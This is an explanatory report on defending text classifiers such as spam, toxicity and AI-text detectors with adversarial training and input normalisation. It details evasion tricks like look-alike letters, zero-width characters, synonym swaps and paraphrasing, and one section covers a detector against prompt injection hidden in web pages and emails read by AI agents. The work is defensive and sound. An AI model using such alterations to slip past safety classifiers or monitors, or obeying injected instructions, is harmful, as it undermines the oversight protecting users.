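# Adversarial training and preprocessing as defences for text classifiers: how many examples they need, when they act, and whether they carry over to new attackers

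## What are adversarial training and preprocessing, and what do they protect against?

Adversarial training and preprocessing are two ways to defend a text classifier against people who alter a text so that the classifier mislabels it. In adversarial training, the developer adds altered texts, with their correct labels, to the classifier's training data. In preprocessing, a separate step cleans up each incoming text before it reaches the classifier. Both defences apply to spam filters, hate-speech filters and detectors of AI-written text, because some authors want to avoid being flagged.

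A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. It learns from labelled texts and stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. The output is usually a score, such as 0.87, and the operator picks the threshold above which a message counts as spam. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. In this report, a "detector" is a classifier that flags a class of text which some authors want to get past it.

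In *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the contest between attackers and classifiers to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past the simple spam filters of the time and leave it readable. Such an email is an adversarial example, which the classifier gets wrong even though a human reader understands it as before. Researchers disagree about how small the change has to be. In the survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) define the change as limited in size and expect humans not to notice it. Biggio and Roli call the insistence on minimal change a misconception, since a real attacker will use whatever changes the task allows. Their view fits spam better, because the recipient can see a misspelt word and still understand the offer.

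### The four attack families

Take the message "Reply today to claim your free holiday."

Character changes keep the wording but alter the spelling or encoding. The sender might write "Reply today to cla1m your fere holiday", replace the Latin "e" in "free" with a Cyrillic "е", or insert invisible zero-width characters between the letters. The last two changes leave the message looking the same on screen, but they change the classifier's input. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary, and an odd character inside "free" produces different tokens. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors of AI-written text and found that simple character edits did the most damage. Zero-width characters reduced one trained classifier's detection rate to zero.

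Word substitution gives "Respond today to collect your complimentary vacation." Every word is spelled correctly, so the characters don't reveal the change. The replaced word doesn't have to be the offensive one. In an example from *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025), replacing "observations" with "terms" made a sentence comparing someone to "most imbeciles" pass as non-toxic. The attack's effect depends heavily on the detector. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in each document with synonyms, the share of AI texts caught by Binoculars, which compares the outputs of two language models, fell from 74% to 30%. The share caught by a classifier trained on labelled examples fell only from 23% to 17%, though it had caught few texts to begin with.

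Paraphrasing keeps the offer but changes the wording, as in "A holiday is yours at no cost if you write back before the day is out." The evidence on how well it evades detection is mixed. When Shill and Nandi ran texts once through DIPPER, a paraphrasing model from 2023, the detector Binoculars still caught 68% of them. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which a paraphraser trained to evade detection cut the average detection rate to 0.1%. Results for one paraphraser are therefore weak evidence about others.

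An attacker can add text to a message while leaving the original words intact. Biggio and Roli recount that spammers padded their emails with "good words", words typical of legitimate mail, to lower their spam scores. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which the added text is what the attackers want to get through. They insert arbitrary or malicious text into a passage, and a search system or an AI judge still rates the passage as relevant.

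Many authors instead sort attacks by level (character, word or sentence), but they disagree about what the sentence level covers. Wang and colleagues use it for adding crafted sentences, while *Modeling the Attack* (2025) and *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) use it for rewriting. The difference matters because a defender can in principle remove inserted text, whereas a paraphrase contains no separate insertion to remove. A single attack can also belong to more than one family. Shill and Nandi point out that the look-alike attack in DetectRL, a public test set for AI-text detectors, swaps words as well as letters, so a result on it does not isolate the effect of swapping letters.

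Much of the evidence on AI-text detectors is based on *RAID*, a collection of over 6 million machine-written texts from 11 language models, with 11 kinds of attack. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), who built it, concluded that attacks easily fooled the detectors of the time.

### Measuring attacks and defences

Suppose a spam filter receives 1,000 spam messages and catches 900, and receives 1,000 legitimate messages and wrongly blocks 20. Its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on texts that nobody has attacked, is (900 + 980) / 2,000, or 94%. Spammers then alter all their messages, and 540 of the 900 that the filter had caught get through. The evasion rate is the share of previously caught spam that now gets through, which is 540 / 900, or 60%. It excludes the 100 spam messages that the filter missed from the start, because the spammers had nothing to gain from altering them.

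Many papers call this figure the attack success rate, but not all calculate it the same way. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) counts successes only among texts that the classifier first got right, which gives the 60% above. *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2024) divides by all the texts selected, which would give 54%. *TextDecepter* (2020) subtracts the accuracy after the attack from the accuracy before it, which gives 54 percentage points if the 100 missed messages stay missed. Defence papers often report how well the classifier resists the attack instead. *GenFighter* (2024) gives accuracy under attack, here 36%. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), on a defence that rewrites the input, gives 100 minus the success rate, here 40% if the base is the 900 messages first classified correctly.

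An attack can look much stronger or weaker depending on which texts are counted. Furniturewala and Zubiaga report that their attack left four toxicity classifiers with an accuracy of 0.21% or less on adversarial inputs, but also that it succeeded on between 33% and 69% of the texts tried. Both can be true if the accuracies cover only texts on which the attack had already worked, and the counts in the paper suggest that they do.

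An evasion rate also depends on how much effort the attacker makes. In many attacks, the attacker submits a variant, looks at the verdict and tries again. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* sets no limit on these queries, and notes that a tighter limit would make any defence look better. Biggio and Roli prefer a curve of the evasion rate against attack strength to a single figure.

When a detector outputs a score, how much text it flags depends on the threshold, so researchers set the threshold by the false-alarm rate, the share of legitimate texts wrongly flagged. For a rate of 1%, the operator ranks 1,000 legitimate messages by score and places the threshold so that only 10 lie above it. The detection rate at that false-alarm rate is the share of target texts above the same threshold. Shill and Nandi set their threshold on half of their human-written documents and checked it on the other half,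 where it flagged 1.1% in one collection and 0.9% in the other. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) report detection rates at false-alarm rates of both 5% and 1% in *DeBERTa-ConPara*.

As long as the threshold stays put, a fall in the detection rate converts into an evasion rate. If *d* is the detection rate before the attack and *d′* the rate after it, then

evasion rate ≥ (*d* − *d′*) / *d*

with equality when the attack pushes no previously missed text over the threshold. For Binoculars under synonym substitution, (74 − 30) / 74 gives at least 59%.

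Measures that summarise performance across all thresholds can hide a drop in detection at a particular threshold. The most common is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen target text scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. When Shill and Nandi paraphrased the AI texts with DIPPER, the AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.854 to 0.935, but its detection rate at 1% false alarms fell. An operator has to run the detector at some threshold, and at this one paraphrasing helped AI texts evade detection.

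The 1% false-alarm rate holds only for unaltered human-written texts. Shill and Nandi also inserted zero-width characters into human-written documents, and a detector that scores texts by how probable their words are under a language model then flagged 98% of them. People do alter their own writing for innocent reasons, such as correcting grammar or reformatting, so a low false-alarm rate on unaltered text is less reassuring than it looks.

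### What each defence changes

Adversarial training changes a classifier's weights, while preprocessing changes the text before the classifier reads it. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) describes two kinds of adversarial training. In the explicit kind, the developer generates attacked texts with an attack program and adds them to the training data. In the implicit kind, the changes are made inside the model's numerical representation of the words. Both kinds add work mostly during training. Preprocessing might use a spelling corrector, a program that rewrites the text, or normalisation, which maps many spellings or encodings to one standard form. It adds work for every incoming text, and because it treats attacked and unattacked texts alike, it must not damage the unattacked ones. A developer can also use both defences. Mady and colleagues train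 on data that contain attacked texts and normalise only the texts that arrive later.

### "Reactive" and "proactive"

Defenders also want to know whether a defence can act before an attack arrives or only afterwards. In older computer security usage, a reactive defence is built from examples of an attack the defender has already seen, while a proactive defence is in place before the defender has seen the attack. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, use "reactive" this way for a defender who learns from past attacks. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) contrasts such a defender with one who models the adversary and simulates attacks.

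Much of the later literature on adversarial examples instead uses "proactive" and "reactive" to describe where a defence sits in the system. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018), a survey centred on image recognition, calls preprocessing reactive because it leaves the model unchanged, and adversarial training proactive because it makes the model itself more robust. *A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Cennamo, Freeman and Kummert, 2019), also about images, distinguishes defences built in during design or training from those a developer adds to a finished classifier. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) likewise classes adversarial training as proactive and the cleaning of corrupted inputs during operation as reactive.

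Furniturewala and Zubiaga use the label the other way round. They call adversarial training against known attacks reactive, because the developer has to keep retraining as attacks evolve, and they call filters for detecting attacked inputs reactive for the same reason. They call their own defence proactive. It switches off the attention heads, small components of the network, that an attack exploits. But they found those heads by running one attack and studying the texts on which it had succeeded. A developer can collect examples for adversarial training in the same way, so their distinction between reactive and proactive defences is hard to sustain.

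Biggio and Roli list retraining as both a reactive and a proactive defence. The reactive form is frequent retraining on newly collected attacks, some of them gathered by honeypots (services left vulnerable on purpose to attract spam and malware). The proactive form is retraining on attacks that the designer has simulated, which they note is close to modern adversarial training. The optimisation may be identical in the two cases, but they differ in where the examples came from and whether real attackers had already used them.

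Preprocessing defences can also be reactive or proactive. After spammers began to hide their messages inside images, a trick that Biggio and Roli date to 2005, defenders added software that extracts the text from a suspect image so that a filter can read it. This defence is reactive because defenders added it after the attack was already in use. A table of look-alike letters drawn up before any spammer has used them would be proactive. Cennamo and colleagues describe a similar split among image defences, although they call both kinds reactive. One defence compares the classifier's predictions on an image before and after simplifying it, and needs no examples of any attack. Another cleans the image with a network that its developers must first train on adversarial examples.

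Whether a defence is reactive or proactive therefore depends on when the defender obtained the examples or rules, not on whether they were used to train the classifier or to clean its input. The same defence can also be reactive against one attack and proactive against another. A spam filter retrained in June on the look-alike characters spammers used in May is reactive against those characters and proactive against anything spammers first try in July, whether or not it works.

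## How does training on adversarial examples lower the evasion rate?

Adversarial training lowers the evasion rate by expanding the training data with the kind of text the classifier gets wrong. If this works, an alteration that once pushed a spam message's score below the threshold no longer does.

### The procedure step by step

The developer starts with labelled texts and a classifier trained on them. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical attack on such a classifier, ToxicTrap, which makes small changes to abusive messages until a toxicity filter accepts them. Suppose a developer runs the same kind of attack on a spam filter that scores "Reply today to claim your free holiday" at 0.94 and flags everything above 0.5.

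1. The attack program replaces each word in turn with a placeholder and records how far the score falls. Here "free" matters most and "holiday" comes second.
2. The program tries substitutes for "free", such as words of similar meaning, misspellings and look-alike letters, and keeps the one that lowers the score most. With "complimentary" the score is 0.71.
3. It moves on to "holiday". With "vacation" the score falls to 0.46, and the filter accepts the message.
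4. The developer adds "Reply today to claim your complimentary vacation" to the training data with the label "spam".
5. After doing the same for many messages, the developer trains the filter again on the original and altered texts together.

ToxicTrap attacks only texts that the classifier judged correctly. It rejects substitutes that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence's measured meaning too much. These checks are imperfect, and a substitution that removes the abuse makes the label wrong.

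Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) ran 25 attack programs against three toxicity classifiers and collected 936,742 altered texts for *TaeBench*, a follow-up to ToxicTrap. Some of the texts were no longer toxic, such as "capable geeks", which one program had produced from "incompetent idiots". The researchers removed duplicates, ungrammatical or unnatural texts, and texts that either of two other models classified as harmless, which left 264,672. In the samples people checked, 89% of the texts were still toxic before filtering and 94% after.

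### The training objective

Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, write the objective of adversarial training as a mixture of two losses. For whole texts it takes this form:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ (1 − α) · L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + α · L(f(x′ᵢ; θ), yᵢ) ]

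- θ stands for the classifier's weights.
- xᵢ is a text in the training data and yᵢ is its correct label.
- f(xᵢ; θ) is the classifier's output for that text, and L is the loss.
- x′ᵢ is an altered version of the text. In the strictest form of the objective it is the worst one, meaning the version with the highest loss among all those an attacker could write without changing the message.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the altered texts count. At α = 0 the formula describes ordinary training.

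The label yᵢ is the same in both terms because altered spam is still spam. L is often the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. With this choice, the holiday message has a loss of 0.06 in its original form and 0.78 after the attack. With α = 0.5, the mixture is 0.03 + 0.39 = 0.42. Over nine-tenths of that comes from the altered version, so training mostly changes the weights to raise the altered message's score.

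Liu and colleagues built their detector to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. The detector scores each sentence and deletes the ones it flags before the agent reads the text. To harden it, they had a language model paraphrase the hidden instructions and trained the detector with different values of α. They tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging and travel tasks. A second language model rewrote each hidden instruction over six rounds, using the outcomes of earlier attempts.

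| α | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 57.6% |
| 0.01 | 3.8% | 50.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 41.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 24.6% |

An attack counts as successful here only if the agent carries out the attacker's goal, so the success rate differs from the evasion rate: an instruction can pass the detector and still fail to sway the agent. The last column shows that the agent completes fewer tasks as α increases, even when nobody attacks. This suggests more false alarms, since every sentence the detector deletes in that case is harmless. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks, the agent completed no tasks at α = 0.1. Liu and colleagues advise tuning α separately for each application.

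### Where the altered texts come from

The formula requires the worst altered version of each text, which is slow to find because words are discrete. No word lies at every point between "free" and "complimentary", so the program cannot raise the loss by moving gradually from one to the other and has to try whole words. If each of the seven words in the holiday message has 20 possible substitutes, there are 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, versions of the message.

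Attack programs avoid testing every combination of word changes by changing one word at a time and keeping the best result, though they may miss a better combination. Bespalov and colleagues used this method against a classifier of Wikipedia comments and succeeded 99.3% of the time, with 48 queries per text. A broader search, which kept several partly altered versions of each text, succeeded 99.7% of the time but took 659 queries. Even the shorter search can take a long time on a large training set. Zhu and colleagues report that 20 variants of ToxicTrap took about 30 hours on one graphics processor to attack the toxic comments in one test collection.

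Running the attack once and reusing the results as a fixed set takes the least computation. Bespalov and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both do this. The developer can also inspect and filter the set before training. However, x′ᵢ was the worst version for the old weights. Once the weights change, the classifier may handle the old examples easily while new alterations still evade it.

**Regenerated examples.** The alternative is to attack the classifier again as it changes. A2T, an attack that Yoo and Qi published in 2021 for use in training, reduces the computation this takes. It ranks words by gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the numbers representing a word change. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every word, whereas the placeholder method needs a query for each one. The saving is moderate. When Bespalov and colleagues tried gradient ranking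 in ToxicTrap, queries fell from 48 to 27 per text. Gradient ranking also requires access to the classifier's weights, which a developer has but an outside attacker usually lacks.

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends regeneration with GREATER, which trains an attacker and a detector of AI-written text together. The attacker uses a separate language model to estimate which words most affect the detector's decision. It replaces them one by one until the detector labels the text human-written, then restores every original word it can without changing that label. The detector trains on the resulting text, or on the most heavily altered version if the attack fails. Both models are updated in the same training step.

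Li and colleagues compared regenerating adversarial examples during training with training the detector on a fixed set, and measured the evasion rate under paraphrasing after each pass through the data. After one pass, the rate was 58% with regeneration and 59% with the fixed set. After six passes, it had fallen to 3% with regeneration but levelled off at 34% with the fixed set. Strengthening the training attack by allowing more queries per text also cut the final rate from 11% to 3%.

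A fixed set of adversarial examples sometimes does better. Liu and colleagues wrote their paraphrases once, and the detector trained on them still resisted attacks that adapted to it. One likely reason is that nobody had optimised the paraphrases against a particular version of the detector, so they remained useful when its weights changed. The researchers also asked for three rewrites in each of seven styles to make the paraphrases more varied.

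**Changes to the embedding.** A classifier turns words into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, before it does anything else. Numbers can change by small amounts, so the developer can skip the search over words and alter the embedding directly. The task is then to find the change δ that maximises the loss, with no entry of δ larger than a limit ε. One backward pass gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and an approximate answer is to move every number by ε in that direction:

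δ = ε · sign(∇L)

The computation is small enough to repeat for every batch of training texts. However, the altered numbers may not correspond to any word or sentence that someone could write, and a small numerical change may not match a small change in meaning. For example, replacing "free" with "complimentary" could move the embedding further than ε allows, so training would not cover that substitution.

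Liu and colleagues note that earlier work on text used embedding changes mainly to improve performance on ordinary inputs. FreeLB++, a 2021 method, adapted one such technique, FreeLB, to defend against word substitution. It removed the limit on the size of the embedding changes and used more steps to search for harmful ones.

The evidence on whether training on altered embeddings works is mixed. Liu and colleagues altered the embedding of a sentence and its context rather than of single words. At α = 0.01, 4.2% of attacks succeeded and 49.4% of tasks were completed, close to the 3.8% and 50.5% for paraphrases. However, Li and colleagues tested two older embedding methods on AI-text detection and found almost no benefit. The average evasion rate was 45% without a defence, and 43% and 48% with the two methods. The studies used different detectors, attacks and limits on the size of the change,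 so it is unclear which of these explains the gap.

Embedding changes also become expensive when the classifier is itself a large language model. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, study a version that alters the numbers passed between the model's inner layers. With eight attack steps for each training step, the attack alone uses about two-thirds of the computation. They reduce the cost in two ways:

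- They freeze the model and train only a small correction to its inner representations, which amounts to 0.0118% of the number of weights in the model.
- They run the attack on a slimmed-down copy of the model, with a quarter of the units in some layers removed, and apply the resulting changes to the full model.

Together these measures cut the computation per training step by an average of 29.6%, with what the researchers call a moderate loss of robustness. Computation falls far less than the number of trained weights because each attack step still has to run most of a large model. The correction has to cover several tokens at the end of the input. When He and colleagues applied it only to the last token, changes to earlier tokens still affected the output.

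### How far the evasion rate falls

The table below compares ToxicTrap, its follow-up and GREATER. F1 measures performance on unattacked texts by combining the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags. A perfect score is 1.

| Study and classifier | Test | Evasion rate before | Evasion rate after | Clean F1 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
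| Bespalov and colleagues, offensive tweets | New attack on the retrained classifier | 72% | 11% | 0.730, 0.738 |
| Bespalov and colleagues, Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) | New attack on the retrained classifier | 99% | 60% | 0.823, 0.823 |
| Bespalov and colleagues, Wikipedia comments (several labels) | New attack on the retrained classifier | 99% | 72% | 0.587, 0.594 |
| Zhu and colleagues, DistilBERT | Stored adversarial examples | 75% | 15% | 0.814, 0.804 |
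| Zhu and colleagues, Detoxify | Stored adversarial examples | 54% | 23% | 0.840, 0.828 |
| Li and colleagues, AI-written text | Average over 16 attacks | 45% | 6% | Not given for English |

Adversarial training lowered the evasion rate in every row. Where the researchers measured performance on clean texts, it dropped little or not at all. How far the evasion rate fell depends heavily on the test. Bespalov and colleagues attacked each classifier again after retraining it. Zhu and colleagues used altered texts that they had produced earlier by attacking other classifiers, and their percentages are the share of those texts that the classifier passed as harmless.

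Both teams trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort the same Wikipedia comments into toxic and harmless. The evasion rate after adversarial training was 60% in the first study and 15% in the second. Zhu and colleagues trained on more varied examples, which may explain part of the difference. Stored examples are also an easier test, because they were not altered to exploit the retrained classifier's remaining weaknesses.

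When a new attack still succeeds, it takes more work. On the retrained Wikipedia classifier, ToxicTrap needed 104 queries per text instead of 48 and altered 13% of the words instead of 7%.

The GREATER average also combines widely varying results. Training cut the evasion rate under paraphrasing from 71% to 3%, but GREATER's own attacker still succeeded against 46% of texts, down from 97% on an undefended detector. Two of the 16 attacks succeeded at most 1.4% of the time before training, which lowers both averages. Li and colleagues' tables give clean accuracy only for German and Urdu, where it rose from 62% to 70% overall.

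When Bespalov and colleagues trained the tweet classifier on examples from five other attack programs, ToxicTrap's evasion rate fell to between 6% and 8%. However, the classifier's F1 score on clean tweets also fell, from 0.730 to 0.685.

### Ignoring the alteration or treating it as a warning sign

Training on adversarial examples can lower the evasion rate by teaching the classifier to ignore the alteration and judge the message underneath, or by teaching it that the alteration is itself a sign of the target class.

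Suppose a spam filter is trained on 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages. Spammers start replacing the Latin "e" with the Cyrillic "е", so the developer adds 500 spam messages altered this way to the training data. Almost every training message that mixes alphabets within a word is now spam. The filter could fit these data by learning either that "free" with Cyrillic letters means the same as "free" or that a word in mixed alphabets means spam. Either rule catches all 500 messages and stops the attack.

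The two rules treat legitimate messages differently when they contain mixed-alphabet words. Suppose the filter receives 10,000 legitimate messages and wrongly blocks 100, a false-alarm rate of 1%. Another 200 contain a mixed-alphabet word because the sender switches between a Russian and an English keyboard. Under the first rule, the false-alarm rate stays at 1%. Under the second, the filter also blocks those 200, and the rate rises to 3%. The developer would not notice this on a test set without such messages, because clean accuracy would look the same under both rules.

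A naive Bayes filter, an old and simple type of spam filter, makes the arithmetic visible. For each feature of a message, it adds this amount to the spam score:

ln( share of spam with the feature / share of legitimate mail with the feature )

In the example, 500 of the 1,500 spam messages now contain a mixed-alphabet word. If 1 of the 1,000 legitimate messages does too, the feature adds ln(0.333 / 0.001), or about 5.8, to the log-odds of spam. This multiplies the odds by 333, enough to outweigh most other evidence. The developer can make the same letter swap in legitimate messages and add them to the training set, labelled "legitimate", until a third of the legitimate mail contains such a word. The ratio is then 1 and its logarithm 0, so the feature no longer counts for or against a message. Modern classifiers do not calculate this ratio explicitly, but they can learn the same correlation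 from their training data, which is why the training set includes altered legitimate messages.

Treating an alteration as a warning sign can be reasonable if innocent people almost never produce it, because flagging it then causes few false positives. Zero-width characters inserted between all the letters of a word may be nearly that rare in innocent text. Synonyms and paraphrases are too common, since hotels write "complimentary" for "free" in ordinary emails and many people use software to reword their own prose.

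Zhu and colleagues altered harmless comments until a toxicity classifier flagged them, and used these alongside altered toxic comments. Training DistilBERT on altered toxic texts alone greatly lowered its evasion rate but raised its false-alarm rate on altered harmless texts from 56% to 75%. For Detoxify, a publicly available toxicity classifier, the false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 23%. Clean F1 fell by only about 0.01 in both cases, so it barely reflected the increase in false alarms.

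Adding altered harmless texts to the training data reduced false alarms, but it worked better when there were about as many of them as altered toxic texts. The Wikipedia training data at first contained about 1,500 altered harmless texts and nearly 198,000 altered toxic ones, and DistilBERT's false-alarm rate fell only to 66%. The researchers then repeated the harmless examples until the two groups were balanced, which lowered the rate to 53% for DistilBERT and 4% for Detoxify. The evasion rates stayed near their new low levels, at 16% and 23% respectively.

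These false-alarm rates were measured on harmless texts chosen because they are hard to classify, so they do not predict how often a filter would block ordinary comments. The Detoxify rates also appear to come from a small sample. They match whole numbers of texts in a set of 126 altered tweets, but not in the set of 1,575 Wikipedia comments that the paper names. If the rates do come from the tweets, the rise from 2% to 23% means that false alarms went from 2 texts to 29.

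Neither ToxicTrap nor GREATER includes altered innocent texts. Li and colleagues reasonably argue that an attacker has no motive to alter human-written text, but innocent writers alter their own work. A detector that flagged every text as AI-written would have an evasion rate of zero on the same tests, so we cannot tell from GREATER's low evasion rates alone which rule its detector learned.

One reason developers leave out altered harmless texts may be the time it takes to produce them. Zhu and colleagues needed about 30 hours to attack one classifier with toxic comments, but 406 hours with harmless ones. Harmless comments made up about 95% of the collection, and the researchers found them harder to alter successfully.

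## How does preprocessing undo an attack before the classifier reads the text?

Preprocessing undoes an attack by turning the altered text back into something the classifier would have read anyway. Write x for the original message, x′ for the altered one, f for the classifier and N for a normaliser, a program that rewrites each incoming text in a standard form. If the normaliser produces the same string from both versions, the classifier must give both the same verdict:

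if N(x′) = N(x), then f(N(x′)) = f(N(x))

If preprocessing restores the original text, a classifier that always gives the same output for the same input will give the same verdict as it would have without the attack, whether it is a naive Bayes filter or a large language model. The developer needs a rule that reverses the alteration, but no adversarial examples. The verdict can still be wrong, because a filter that would have missed the original spam will also miss the altered copy.

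The condition fails when the normaliser has no rule for the alteration. A rule for the Cyrillic "е" does not correct "fere". Adding rules covers more attacks, but eventually the normaliser merges texts that differ in meaning. At the extreme, a normaliser that deleted every text would satisfy the equation for all attacks but leave the classifier with no text to classify.

### Coverage against meaning

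*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) presents a defence against typos built around this trade-off. The attacker may edit each word once, by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or swapping two neighbouring letters, but must keep the first and last characters in place. Under these rules, the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million versions. The defence replaces each word with a stand-in, and the classifier trains and runs only on the stand-ins.

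The typo "aut" could come from "at" or "aunt". If preprocessing replaces these words with different stand-ins, "aut" can get only one of them, and an attacker can use the typo to disguise the other word. If the words share a stand-in, the typo does no harm, but the classifier can no longer distinguish "at" from "aunt". Jones and colleagues use "stability" for how often all versions of a text get the same encoding, and "fidelity" for how well the encodings preserve the information needed for classification.

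They grouped 100,000 common English words in two ways. The broad grouping puts two words together if they share a possible typo or are linked by a chain of words that do. For example, it groups "at" with "about" because each shares a typo with "abet". The selective grouping merges words only where the gain in stability outweighs the loss in fidelity, and it gives common words more weight. The table shows averages over six tasks for BERT, a language model that many text classifiers build on.

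| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without a defence | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with the broad grouping | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| BERT with the selective grouping | 76.1% | 71.3% |

With the selective grouping, the attacker can turn only about 6% of correct verdicts into errors, compared with about 92% for undefended BERT. The figures for the two groupings are also stronger evidence than the one for BERT alone. Most texts have only a few possible encodings under the groupings, so the researchers could check them all, but their search for undefended BERT was limited and may have missed worse typos. The selective grouping lowers accuracy on unattacked text by 10 points. Even then, the equal-string condition held completely for only some texts. Every permitted typo led to a single encoding for 66% of the sentences in a set of film reviews, but for only 25% of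 the texts in a task on whether one passage implies another.

### One phrase, step by step

Look-alike letters and invisible characters are easier to reverse than typos because English words rarely contain them except in an attack. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, assigns different numbers to the Latin "e" and the Cyrillic "е". Suppose a sender alters "free holiday" by making the first "e" Cyrillic and the second "é", doubling the space, and putting a zero-width space inside "holiday". The phrase now has 14 characters instead of 12. In the table, ␣ marks an ordinary space and the dot marks the invisible character.

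| Step | Effect on this phrase | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before normalising | None | frеé␣␣hol·iday |
| Look-alike table | Replaces the Cyrillic "е" with the Latin "e" | freé␣␣hol·iday |
| Unicode decomposition | Splits "é" into "e" and an accent, then drops the accent | free␣␣hol·iday |
| Removal of format characters | Deletes the zero-width space | free␣␣holiday |
| Collapse of spaces | Turns two spaces into one | free␣holiday |

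The order of the steps can matter. Suppose the sender uses the Russian letter "ё" and the look-alike table lists only the plain Cyrillic "е". The look-alike step leaves "ё" unchanged. Decomposition then splits it into "е" and two dots, and the normaliser drops the dots. The Cyrillic "е" remains because the look-alike step has already run. Decomposing before the look-alike step would avoid this.

Many programs already apply NFKC, a standard form of Unicode normalisation, but it does not stop this attack. NFKC replaces characters that Unicode defines as variants of another character, such as the full-width "ｆ" used in East Asian typesetting or the bold "𝐟" used in mathematics. Unicode does not define the Cyrillic "е" as a variant of the Latin "e", although they have the same shape, so NFKC leaves it unchanged.

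Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested two preprocessing steps on a detector of AI-written English. When they replaced about 60 letters per text with look-alikes, 41% of the texts evaded the detector. NFKC normalisation left that rate at 41%. Adding a table that mapped common look-alikes to Latin letters reduced it to 2%. A complete table would have reduced it to zero, so theirs probably lacked some of the substitutes.

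The same detector, at its default threshold, flagged 76.3% of human-written research abstracts as AI-written. A look-alike table cannot correct such errors because it only restores the result the detector would have produced without the attack.

### The Adversarial Text Normalizer

Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022), in *Adversarial Text Normalization*, describe a larger set of rules, developed at Meta for the kinds of alteration common on social media. Their program, the Adversarial Text Normalizer, runs before the text is split into tokens and handles three kinds of change:

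- To remove inserted characters, it splits the text at spaces and counts the punctuation marks inside each word. If there are more than a set number and the word does not look like a web address, it replaces the marks with spaces and joins up the single letters that remain.
- To reverse substitutions, it looks up unusual Unicode characters in tables that give the matching keyboard character.
- To restore censored words, it compares the text with patterns made from a list of terms that users often disguise. This turns "k!ll" back into "kill".

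The researchers tested it on five hate-speech classifiers and on five models for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement supports or contradicts another. They chose models already trained on adversarial examples written by people. A program then altered the test texts. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over the five models for each task. The hate-speech figures come from the *Learning from the Worst* test set and the inference figures from the first of three rounds of Adversarial NLI.

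| Alteration | Hate speech: attacked | Hate speech: normalised | Inference: attacked | Inference: normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 | 60.6 | 60.5 |
| Zero-width characters | 46.5 | 74.3 | 38.3 | 60.5 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 | 45.6 | 59.6 |
| Look-alike Unicode letters | 55.5 | 73.5 | 44.6 | 59.4 |
| Inserted punctuation | 48.5 | 57.9 | 33.3 | 41.3 |
| Inserted spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 | 36.4 | 37.4 |
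| Keyboard look-alikes, such as "@" for "a" | 53.9 | 54.2 | 43.6 | 43.3 |
| Typos | 59.6 | 59.6 | 45.4 | 45.3 |

The results closely match the equal-string argument. Where a character has only one plausible reading, as with zero-width characters and decorative fonts, the normaliser recovers nearly all of the lost score. The most extreme case was on HateCheck, another hate-speech test, where zero-width characters cut one classifier's score from 49.5 to 0.6 and normalising restored it to 49.5.

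Inserted punctuation and spaces are harder to remove because both also have ordinary uses, and the normaliser has to infer which ones the attacker added. In the paper's example, it rebuilds the words of a heavily punctuated sentence but leaves three stray commas. Because the result still differs slightly from the original, the classifier may misclassify it. For one classifier, normalising text with inserted spaces lowered the score by 1.3 points. The normaliser has no rules for keyboard look-alikes or typos, and it changed almost nothing on those attacks.

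BERT, one of the inference models, scored 53.8 with and without zero-width characters, because its software deletes them before it forms tokens. Some classifiers therefore already include part of this defence, so adding a normaliser helps them less.

The normaliser did much worse against people. Bitton and colleagues asked security specialists to write hateful texts that would get past the classifiers, and halfway through the session gave them the normaliser's code to look for gaps. On the 98 resulting texts, many of which used typos and keyboard look-alikes, the normaliser raised the average score from 39.52 to 41.32. Bitton and colleagues claim sufficient gains even against attackers who adapt, but an improvement of under two points hardly supports this. The test shows that an attacker who knows the rules can quickly switch to an alteration they do not cover.

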